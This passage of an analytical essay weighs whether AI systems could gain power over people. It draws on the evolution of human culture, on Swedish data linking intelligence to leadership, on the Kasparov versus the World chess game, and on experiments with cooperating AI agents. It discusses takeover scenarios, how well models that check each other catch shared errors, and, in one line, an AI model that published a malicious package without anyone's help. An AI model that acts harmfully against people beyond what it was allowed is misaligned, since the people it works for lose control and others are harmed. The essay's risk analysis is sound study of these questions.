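This is the best of the natural cases because the Polar Inuit wanted the tools but couldn't recreate them in about 40 years. Their first new kayaks resembled the wide ones of Baffin Island rather than the slim ones of West Greenland, which suggests that they learned the design from the newcomers.

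The Tasmanian case is better known and much more disputed. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a population that historians often put at about 4,000 when Europeans arrived. Earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools and eaten fish, but archaeologists find little sign of either from the past 3,500 years or so. In 2004 Joseph Henrich argued that the population had become too small to maintain its more difficult skills. Others think Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals gave them more food for the same effort, in which case stopping was a sensible choice.

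### Why a smaller population might lose skills

Henrich's explanation depends on a simple model. Each learner copies the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better through luck or insight, and a larger population will produce more of these. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(\varepsilon + \ln N)$$

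- $\bar{z}$ is the population's average skill, and $\Delta \bar{z}$ is its change per generation.
- $\alpha$ measures how much skill learners typically lose in copying. It is larger for harder skills.
- $\beta$ measures how much learners' results vary.
- $N$ is the number of people who share knowledge with each other.
- $\varepsilon$ is a constant, about 0.577.

Skill grows only if $\ln N$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta - 0.577$. This takes about 1,700 people when $\alpha$ is 8 times $\beta$, about 4,500 when it is 9 times $\beta$, and about 12,400 when it is 10 times $\beta$. An isolated population of 4,000 would therefore maintain a skill with the first ratio and gradually lose skills with the other two, even if its members were as intelligent as everyone else.

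Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objected to this model and a related one. One of their objections was that population size has no effect if children learn only from their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that field studies show people learning first from their parents and later from experts. If people copy the best person a fraction $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by $p$, which slows change but leaves the population needed the same.

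That reply only works if children lose no skill, on average, when they copy their parents. If they lost as much as people who copy experts, and did half their learning from parents, the skill that required 1,700 people would require about 2.8 million. The true loss is probably in between, so the required population could be far larger than in the original model.

### Whether larger groups really do better

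In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size by having 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 (*Bigger groups make better tools*, Science News Explores). The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which caught more food but was easier to get wrong. In each of 15 rounds, they chose which to make and could learn from others in their group. Small groups were much more likely to give up the net and lose the ability to make it. Henrich ran a similar experiment that year and told Yong (*United We Improve*, 2013) that for making complex tools "it's better to be social than smart".

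Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed Derex's data and reached the opposite conclusion, that the larger groups did worse. Such experiments are difficult partly because 16 people make eight times as many attempts as two, so their best result will usually be better even if nobody learns from anyone else. To show that sharing knowledge helps, researchers have to compare a large group with the same number of people working in small groups.

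Comparisons of real societies also give mixed results. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten societies in Oceania. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding societies, larger populations had more numerous and more complex tools, even after accounting for the risk of food shortages. But similar comparisons of hunter-gatherers, the people the theory was meant to explain, have found no such link. A Leiden University summary, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), reports that Vaesen and colleagues found no data tying population size directly to the rate of innovation and consider the Tasmanian record inconsistent with the models.

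Henrich and colleagues answer that a census is the wrong measure, because a band of 30 hunters who often visit their neighbours may share knowledge with thousands of people. Their answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers measure contact independently, because they can explain any small society with complex tools by assuming it had more contact. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper and said little depends on it.

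The case of the Polar Inuit is enough to show that isolated groups can lose useful skills. Any precise relationship between population size and technology is much less well supported and remains in dispute.

### Better tools without understanding

Boyd later helped test whether people can improve a tool they don't understand. The tool was a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Students in Lille worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student.

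The wheel's average speed on a student's final attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students in each chain to 146 for the last. The maximum possible was 154. Students' average score on a ten-question test of why some wheels are faster than others stayed at about 4.5. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. Most theories covered only one of the two factors that affect speed, and students who inherited one of these tended to ignore the other factor.

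The wheel experiment is direct evidence that accumulated technology can exceed its makers' understanding. But the first students reached 80 per cent of the maximum speed on their own, so individual intuition accounted for much of the wheel's performance. In another experiment, on toolmaking, deliberate changes produced more innovation than random ones, although groups still made more complex tools than individuals working for the same amount of time. A physicist could also calculate the best arrangement of the wheel without seeing earlier attempts. People may have developed bows and kayaks the way the students improved the wheel, but nobody could have built a nuclear reactor by adjusting an earlier one without knowing about neutrons.

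Ellen Clarke and Cecilia Heyes made a related criticism in a 2017 review of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. They were sympathetic to his general view that people owe their success more to accumulated culture than to individual cleverness. But they thought he hadn't explained in enough detail which mental processes make cultural learning possible, or how selection acts on its results. *Beyond social learning* (2021) argues that focusing on how people learn from each other can distract researchers from other causes of cumulative culture.

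### Culture needs brains too

Henrich accepts that culture brings power only to minds that can absorb it. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) say that the human line gained 56 billion neurons over about two million years. They say evolution favoured this increase because it helped people learn from each other and pass knowledge on, rather than solve problems alone. As useful knowledge accumulated, people who could absorb more of it left more children, and their larger brains could then support still more knowledge.

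This process is hard to start. A large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth dangerous, so it is an advantage only if there is plenty to learn, but there is little to learn until brains are large. Henrich suggests that humans overcame this problem through an unusual combination of circumstances, including life on the ground, free hands, and larger groups for protection against predators. He calls this explanation speculative. If it is right, it would explain why the process has happened in only one species.

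Nobody can divide human power into a share due to brains and a share due to culture. Franklin's men had human brains but died without the local culture, while a chimpanzee raised in a human home has the culture but lacks the right brain. Because each comparison completely removes either the brain or the culture, neither shows what would happen if a mind kept all of human culture and became much more intelligent, which is the case that matters for AI.

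### What follows for AI

Vinding argued that learning to accumulate knowledge was a "zero-to-one" step, which nobody can repeat. On this reading of the evidence, an AI system that accumulates knowledge slightly faster than people would only improve on something civilisation already does, as a brilliant new colleague would.

This argument depends mostly on the word "slightly". People took about 10,000 years to get from farming to nuclear reactors. A system that could make comparable progress in ten years would also only be improving on an existing process, but that would do little to reassure the people living alongside it.

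The other reading is that larger brains were what made humans powerful. If tripling the size of an ape's brain was enough, a similarly modest change to an AI system might suddenly make it much more powerful. But humans had modern brains long before they had modern technology, which counts against this reading. Recent experience with AI also counts against it. Developers have increased training computation far more than threefold, and the gains have been large but spread over many generations of models.

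In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano argued that the difference between chimpanzees and humans is a poor guide to how quickly AI might advance. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, and only weakly for designing technology or passing on knowledge. Humans have a much smaller lead on the tasks chimpanzees were selected for. When nothing has been improving an ability, a few simple changes may improve it enormously. Evolution also can't look ahead, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less than their group does from passing on what they know.

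AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system more useful than the last. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to grow more smoothly than human technology did, with somewhat weaker systems in use before each stronger one arrives. This argument is about how suddenly AI will become powerful, and it implies no limit on how powerful AI could become.

Christiano is probably right that evolution wasn't selecting for engineering ability. But his argument is least reassuring about abilities that developers aren't trying to improve, and no company trains its products to take over a country. If the ability to do so consists of skills that customers pay for, such as planning and persuasion, it should improve as they do, which would give some warning. If it also depends on something that nobody measures or trains for, it could appear suddenly, for the same reason that technology did in apes.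 Even abilities that people measure can improve quickly, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did in 2026.

AGI need not follow the human path, whichever explanation of that path is correct. Many of the limits on how people accumulate knowledge are biological. People spend years growing up, share ideas slowly through speech, and die with much of what they know. A company can copy an AI system exactly and keep it indefinitely. In Henrich's equation, $\alpha$ would then be close to zero, and even a population of one would improve from one generation to the next, provided the system tried new things. Exact copies that never varied would also have a $\beta$ of zero and would not improve.

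An AI system can also begin with what people have written, so on many subjects it wouldn't lack knowledge the way Franklin's men did. Written records would help it less with knowledge that people use without understanding. A model that read interviews with the Fijian women could learn which fish they avoid, but their explanations would contradict each other. If nobody had written down how to build a kayak before the epidemic, the model would have had to work it out for itself, which the surviving Polar Inuit tried and failed to do.

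## Whether more intelligent people gain more power

Comparing humans with apes can't separate the effects of brains from those of culture, but people in the same country share most of their culture and differ in intelligence. If intelligence brings power, the most intelligent of them should have the most power. Chollet thinks they clearly don't, and LeCun has made a similar point about which people dominate others. Both see this as a reason to doubt that intelligent machines would take control. Economists and psychologists have measured how strongly intelligence and power are related in people.

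### Swedish chief executives

For decades the Swedish military tested nearly every man in the country at about 18. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) matched the results of 1.3 million men to company records from 2004 to 2010, when 26,000 of them ran a company. The written test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and scored him on qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Success in business can't have raised these scores, because the tests came first.

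The typical chief executive of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the cognitive test and 92 per cent in the interview, and was taller than 74 per cent. He earned more than 99.9 per cent. In predicting who would run a company of any size, the interview score had nearly twice the weight of the cognitive score, and a centimetre of height had the same weight as about 0.9 IQ points.

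Only 148 men in the data ran large companies, and about 25 of them came from the top 4 per cent in cognitive ability. A man in that top group therefore had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of running a large company, roughly four times the average man's. There were so few of these jobs that 99.7 per cent of the top group would have missed out even if companies had chosen their leaders purely by test score, so the low odds alone are weak evidence about whether intelligence matters. The better evidence against intelligence as the main route to the top is that about 123 of the 148 came from outside that group.

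Cognitive ability, interview score and height together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in the size of the companies these men ran and about 9 per cent of the variation in their pay. Adams and colleagues doubt that talented men simply avoided the top jobs. For every chief executive of a large company, there were more than 100 men in lower management with a better combination of scores than the typical large-company chief executive.

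Pay and company size are imperfect measures of power. A chief executive can close a factory, but the board can dismiss him. Most of these men were also appointed, so the data partly reflect what boards look for. Founders who still ran their family firms scored lower on average than chief executives of companies that no family controlled, although the founders' firms were also much smaller.

### Swedish politicians

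Politicians have power over people who don't work for them. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests to study men who stood for office in Sweden between 1991 and 2010. On the cognitive test, the average mayor scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, which is higher than about 75 per cent of men. The average member of parliament scored 0.84 standard deviations above, which is higher than about 80 per cent.

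Family background explains only a small part of this. Politicians also scored higher than their own siblings, by about 70 per cent of the gap between politicians and the population. But several other professions scored higher still, as the figures for 2011 show. Both tests use a scale from 1 to 9:

| Group (men only) | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
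| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Unsuccessful council candidates | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| All men, 1991–2010 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

The leadership score comes from the psychologist's interview. The people who run companies and governments score well on both intelligence and leadership, while the economists who advise them score higher on intelligence and lower on leadership. Mayors score slightly below members of parliament, although Swedes often regard mayors as more influential. Municipalities spend about a quarter of Sweden's national income and employ a fifth of the country's workers.

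These results fit the claim that the most intelligent people don't run the world, but not the stronger claim that intelligence doesn't help people gain power. They come from one stable democracy, where voters and parties decide who gets into office. They can't show who would win power by force, as small groups of conquerors have done, or what a doctor with a score of 9 could have achieved in politics.

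Estimates for the United States suggest a stronger link between intelligence and power. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability* reports that about half of the American leaders studied had attended a university whose average test scores suggest top 1 per cent ability. That would make people of this ability about 50 times as common among leaders as in the population. The share ranged from 21 per cent of members of the House of Representatives to 90 per cent of academics at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

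But nobody tested these leaders. A famous university also provides useful friends, and some students get in with below-average scores. An earlier estimate of this kind suggested that 39 per cent of chief executives at America's 500 largest companies were in the top 1 per cent. In Sweden, where Adams and colleagues had test results, only 17 per cent of chief executives at large companies were even in the top 4 per cent.

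### Mathematically precocious children

The Swedish test gives everyone in the top 4 per cent the same overall score, so it is little use for studying the most exceptional people. An American project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, followed some such people from childhood. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) covers 1,650 people who had been in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning at 13. About four decades later, 4.1 per cent had a permanent post at a major research university and 2.3 per cent, or about 38 people, were top executives at well-known or very large companies. The whole group had published 7,572 academic articles and obtained 681 patents.

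Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, reject the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering above some level. They divided more than 2,300 children, all in the top 1 per cent of ability, into four groups by their scores at age 13 on a university entrance test. The test was meant for students about four years older, so it was hard enough to separate the very able from the extraordinary. More than 25 years later, people in the highest group were more likely than those in the lowest to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the top 5 per cent.

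The project also followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. Of these, 44 per cent earned a doctorate, compared with under 2 per cent of the general population, and 15 per cent earned a patent, compared with about 1 per cent. One became a deputy assistant to a US president, and another put on 500 musical productions.

Doctorates and patents show what people can do with ideas, not how well they can get others to obey. The group is also too small to reveal much about the highest offices. Even if ability at this level made someone a thousand times as likely to become president, a group of 320 would probably contain no presidents. The project cannot completely separate ability from opportunity either, because it selected talented children partly to help them, and Lubinski and Benbow report that enough extra education improves later careers.

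### Why brilliant rulers are rare

Nobody has a good measure of a person's total influence over others, but income provides a rough idea of how strong the link with intelligence might be. Dal Bó and colleagues calculated an "earnings score", which compares each person's income with that of people of similar age and education in the same kind of work. Its correlation with the cognitive score was 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suppose that influence has the same correlation with intelligence, and that both follow a bell curve. Then

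$$\text{expected influence} = 0.17 \times \text{test score}$$

where both are in standard deviations above the average. Someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence, which is about 1 person in 740, would be expected to have 0.51 standard deviations more influence than average. That is more than about 70 per cent of people. The true correlation is probably higher, since the earnings score leaves out whatever people gain by getting more education or entering a better-paid field. Doubling it to 0.34 would put the same person above 85 per cent.

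In a population of a million, about 1,350 people are at least three standard deviations above average in intelligence. If the correlation between intelligence and influence is 0.17, about seven of them would be among the thousand most influential people, compared with one or two if intelligence made no difference. These brilliant people would have about five times the usual chance of reaching the top thousand, but more than 99 per cent of the top thousand would still not be brilliant, mostly because brilliant people are so rare.

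### Outside the human range

A trait can seem to matter less than it does when a study includes only a narrow range of cases, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Weight hardly predicts who wins among boxers in one weight class, because they all weigh about the same, but it would predict the result very well if flyweights fought heavyweights.

The same could be true of intelligence. Suppose that test scores varied $k$ times as much as they do among humans, while each extra point brought the same influence as before and everything else that affects influence stayed the same. The correlation would become

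$$r = \frac{0.17k}{\sqrt{(0.17k)^2 + 0.97}}$$

where 0.97 is the part of the variation in influence that intelligence doesn't explain among humans. With $k = 1$, this gives the original 0.17. With $k = 10$, it gives 0.87. Intelligence would go from being a minor influence on who has power to being the main one, although an extra point would be worth no more than before. A low correlation among people is therefore compatible with a very large effect of differences much greater than those between people.

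Extending the line to machines gives almost no information about how powerful they would be. On that line, a mind 30 standard deviations above the human average would have an expected influence 5.1 standard deviations above average, a level that only about 1,400 people alive today would reach. But test scores rank people against other people, and no human has been anywhere near 30 standard deviations above average, so nobody knows what such a score would involve. The relationship might also change at higher levels of intelligence. Extra intelligence is useless in noughts and crosses once a player knows how to avoid losing, but it might become far more valuable if it made possible something that no human can do.

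Yudkowsky makes the first half of this argument without the statistics. Chollet had written that people with exceptional IQs don't solve major outstanding problems, and Scott Aaronson answered, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" None of the three ruled a country, though Einstein turned down an offer to become president of Israel. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky says he can easily imagine a world in which a mind with a brain 100 times the size of von Neumann's, thinking a million times faster, could achieve an enormous amount. Von Neumann himself could still be no more impressive in that world than he was in ours. If so, we can't infer from von Neumann's career whether we live in that world.

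A sceptic can reply that the same career doesn't show that we live in that world. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, denies that intelligence is "a boundless continuum of potency". He describes it as a collection of separate devices, each with knowledge for its own kind of problem, and he counts winning friends and influencing people as one of those problems. On this view, improving one device needn't improve another. He adds that a mind has to learn about the world by testing explanations against it, which it can do only as fast as events happen, so faster thinking wouldn't speed up learning by the same amount.

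The Swedish results give Pinker some support, since the interview was a better predictor than the cognitive test of who would run a company. But the two scores had a correlation of 0.34, so the abilities they measure aren't entirely separate. The human data also provide slight evidence against a ceiling. Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay rose fairly steadily with cognitive ability, even across four groups within the top 4 per cent, and the American project found no level above which ability stopped helping. If more intelligence stops bringing an advantage at some point, that point is probably not just below the level of the cleverest people. This is a reason to expect a somewhat more intelligent mind to do somewhat better, but not to expect it to take over.

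Pinker also argues that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat", because people would have to build its chips, power supply and robots. This claim is too strong for software connected to the internet, since Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package without anyone agreeing to help it. It is much more plausible for chip factories, which no AI can yet build or run without people.

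### Kasparov versus the World

Studies of careers compare individuals with one another. The risk from a superhuman machine also depends on how a single outstanding mind would do against many ordinary ones working together. The 1999 chess game that Yudkowsky cites against Chollet came close to testing this. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played White against the World, a team that anyone could join on a website run by Microsoft. More than 50,000 people took part. For each move, four teenage players each made a recommendation, members of the public debated the options on a forum, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. Each side had a day to make its move.

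Kasparov won in 62 moves, but the game took four months, and the result was in doubt for much of that time. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, suggested an unusual early move that led to a complicated position, and the voters followed her recommendations for much of the game. Kasparov said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game.

Yudkowsky blames the World's defeat on the slowness of speech and concludes in MIRI's reply that "humans often just don't agglomerate very efficiently". If he is right, a machine wouldn't need as much computing power as all human brains combined to outthink humanity, and might only need to be somewhat better than the best individual.

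The World may also have lost for reasons other than slow speech. It chose its moves by vote, so a player who had found the best move still had to persuade thousands of weaker players to pick it. The forum was also public, and Kasparov read it during the game. Most of the 50,000 probably added little to the analysis, so Kasparov may really have been playing against a few dozen strong players. Still, the crowd played far better than its average member, who would have lost to him quickly. The game is evidence that people combine their abilities less well than they ideally could, but also that even a clumsy way of combining them can nearly match the best player alive.

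Chess also suits a single strong mind because a team can't divide up the moves and play them all at once. Suppose instead that Kasparov had played a separate game against each of the 50,000, with one day for each round of moves. Even without sleeping, he would have had less than two seconds per move, and he would have lost many games that he could easily have won one at a time. Governing a country or fighting a war is more like those 50,000 games, because people must make thousands of decisions on the same day. A machine that could run many copies of itself would have less trouble with this than Kasparov, if the copies could work together.

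In 2007 Kasparov tried to run for president of Russia. The law required his supporters to hold a large nominating meeting, and he withdrew because they couldn't find anyone in Moscow willing to rent them a hall.

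## Whether AI systems can work together and build on each other's knowledge

A company could run 50,000 copies of a chess program, each playing its own game, which would solve Kasparov's problem of having too little time. Those copies would never need to communicate, but the people in most large projects do. Human groups rely on a shared language, enough trust to cooperate, a division of labour, and ways to teach newcomers and preserve what earlier members learned. Without equivalents of these, millions of AI copies would work separately.

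Researchers have tested this by putting language models into groups as agents. An agent in these experiments is a model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching the web or messaging another agent, and receives the result before choosing the next one.

### Agreeing on conventions

Language models learn from much the same text, so two of them can exchange plans or computer code immediately. But groups also need conventions that their shared language doesn't settle, such as what to call a new file. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents would develop a convention with nobody in charge.

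One experiment used populations of 24 agents, all running the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own last five interactions, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. With each of the four models tested, the whole population came to use a single letter, which took about 15 rounds for three of the models. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

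Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that when they asked the models whether they were playing with one partner or a whole population, the models always said one partner. The models also said the best strategy was to stick with the first letter that worked. If the agents had strictly followed this strategy, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would have stayed divided.

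That answers most of the objection, but very simple programs also converge on one letter in this game, at about the same speed. Forming a convention therefore takes little intelligence, so success is weak evidence that agents could agree on something harder, such as who should give way when two plans conflict.

The experiment is more informative about how easily a group can be taken over. Once a population had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used a different one. In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change the whole group's habit. For the models, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The lowest figure came from a population of 48, where 2 per cent is one agent. A single faulty or hostile agent could therefore redirect some AI groups, but a person could also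 use this weakness to try to break up a group that had turned hostile.

### Learning to trust each other

Agents with separate goals also have to cooperate when each could gain by cheating. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied this with a game in which 12 agents each start with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents form pairs, and one member of each pair may give some of its resources to the other, which receives double the amount. All the agents gain if they all give, but each can do better in the short run by accepting gifts and giving nothing. No two agents meet twice, so giving can benefit an agent only through its reputation. Donors see how generous the recipient was in the previous round, and how generous that recipient's partner had been before that.

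Vallinder and Hughes had AI agents play a game over ten generations, and ran the experiment five times with each of three models. At the end of each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game started again.

Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined slightly in all five with GPT-4o, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose in several runs before collapsing. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open by giving 40 per cent of its resources, while one from the tenth generation planned to give 62 per cent and had detailed rules for responding to stingy partners. A first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to give 20 per cent, and a tenth-generation one 6 per cent. Small differences at the start seemed to matter a great deal. First-generation agents gave away between 50 and 54 per cent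 on average in the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two where it did not.

Vallinder and Hughes then let donors give up some of their own resources to destroy some of a recipient's, because such punishment helps people keep cooperating. The Claude agents used this punishment in 0.06 per cent of encounters and became somewhat richer on average. The Gemini agents used it in 14 per cent and became much poorer.

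The Claude runs look like a small case of cumulative culture, since each generation inherited advice and added to it. But new Claude agents may tend to write more generous strategies than the ones they read, and generosity would then rise even if survival didn't depend on wealth. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged they couldn't rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes the comparison their study lacked, in a similar experiment where one population changes without any selection.

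All three models are long out of date, so their ranking has no bearing on current systems. The variation between runs of the same model is more interesting, because it suggests that testing agents one at a time can't show how a society of them will behave. More cooperation isn't always better. As Vallinder and Hughes point out, agents working for rival firms might cooperate to fix prices, and a population of AI systems would need the same ability to cooperate in order to act against people.

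### Dividing the work

Early attempts to make AI agents share a job went badly. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular multi-agent systems, mostly with GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, and found that they failed on between 41 and 86.7 per cent of tasks. The paper's final version covers more than 1,600 records of such work and sorts the failures into 14 kinds, grouped under poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results.

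Those failure rates describe old models, but groups of newer models have failed in the same ways. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that worked together to estimate probabilities. In one case, the agents' criticism of each other suppressed a correct minority view. In another, later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. Human committees can fail in both of these ways too.

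Groups of AI agents can also do much better than single agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among several subagents, which work at the same time. A group led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2 per cent higher than Claude Opus 4 alone on the company's own test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms. The group succeeded by dividing up the companies, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

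The developers had to write better instructions for the lead agent on how to delegate. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple questions. When one lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the car industry's problems in 2021 and two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The subagents couldn't coordinate with each other, and the lead agent couldn't redirect them until they had finished.

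Anthropic's group also used far more computation than the single agent. The company reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a group about 15 times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, token use accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the 90 per cent gain may therefore have come from using nearly four times as many tokens rather than from working together.

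Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, removed this advantage by giving groups and single agents the same total budget. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, with four ways of organising a group. In some groups the agents worked separately and someone merely collected their answers. In others they debated, reported to a central agent, or did both. The table gives the change in average score compared with a single agent:

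| Task | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Technical work through typed commands | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis suits a group because different agents can read company filings and news reports at the same time. But the Minecraft tasks consist of steps that depend on each other. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, so two agents did unnecessary work and all the agents used part of the budget on messages.

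Adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This is a rough rule, since on the office tasks a single agent scored 63 per cent and one kind of group still did slightly better. If the rule holds for newer models, groups will become less useful on any given task as the models improve, and most useful on tasks at the edge of what one agent can do.

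The equal budget makes this the better test of teamwork, but Anthropic's unequal comparison may be closer to the situation that worries Karnofsky. A population of AI systems that controlled millions of chips wouldn't be limited to the budget of a single agent, so it could run several even if they wasted a good deal of computing power.

Larger groups of agents waste more effort. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, on web development tasks, each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight and more in larger groups. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The number of pairs who might need to talk rises from 28 in a group of eight to 3,160 in a group of 80. But people also work best in small teams, and they build organisations of a hundred thousand by joining teams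 together. An efficient team size of eight therefore does not limit how many agents could work towards the same goal.

### Making the same mistakes

A group's members can correct each other only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong answers to choose from. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when different companies had built them.

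Random choice is a rather low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would fall for them too. Wenger and Kenett, whom Kim, Garg and colleagues cite, made a fairer comparison with people in an experiment on creative tasks. They found that the models' responses were much more similar to each other than people's were.

A simple formula gives the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

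$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

- $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts.
- $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent.

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, 4 per cent of false claims would be accepted by both. This share would rise to 9.8 per cent if their errors had a correlation of 0.36.

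Having models from different companies check each other may only slightly reduce the number of false claims that get through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 models whose weights anyone can download. They estimated each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 if they came from the same family and 0.26 if they came from different families. Both models accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 per cent in different-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' activity, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs.

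The formula shows why a more accurate checker can be more useful than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate from 20 to 15 per cent reduces them to 6.8 per cent.

Checking for contradictions can reveal some of the mistakes that two models share, even without an answer key. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that 61 is larger than 72, they have made the same mistake. But if both accept only the false statement, they don't contradict themselves, so the check misses the mistake. In the worst case that Gorbett and colleagues report for the models' written answers, 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but checking for contradictions could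 establish only that at least 11 per cent were.

Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of numbers. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. On the standard formula for averaging correlated votes, $n$ votes with an average correlation of $r$ are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent votes. Nine votes are worth two if $r$ is about 0.44. At that correlation, a thousand votes would be worth only 2.3. So a million copies could read a million documents, but asking all of them the same hard question might be little better than asking three independent experts.

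### Teaching and remembering

An AI developer can train a model once and copy it, so every copy has the skills the model learned in training, whereas a medical school has to teach each doctor separately. A developer can also train a new model on an older one's answers, which passes on the older model's mistakes along with its knowledge.

Copies of an AI system share what they learn on the job much less easily. If one copy works out how to repair a firm's unusual database, the others don't gain that knowledge. A human employee would remember the repair without trying, but the copy will usually lose what it learned when the task ends, unless it writes the lesson down or the developer later uses the record for training.

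An AI agent's written notes can improve the work of other agents without any retraining. Anthropic gave one agent a badly described software tool and had it use the tool dozens of times, then rewrite the description to help others avoid the problems it had met. Later agents that read the new description finished their tasks in 40 per cent less time, although people had chosen the tool and set up the exercise.

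But notes leave things out. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far worse at the games of ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its notes and not its hidden reasoning. An agent that hands a half-finished job to another in a short message probably loses information too. Kim, Gu and colleagues think this is one reason groups of agents did badly at planning, since a single agent keeps everything it has seen while a group must compress it into messages.

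People have the same problem with handovers, but they can't solve it by copying their memories. A developer can give one agent's full record to another, up to the limit of what the model can take in at once, so AI groups could become much better at sharing knowledge than human groups have ever been.

### How much culture is in the training data

AI systems learn from each other. They also gain knowledge from the human writing in their training data, without having to take part in the society that produced it.

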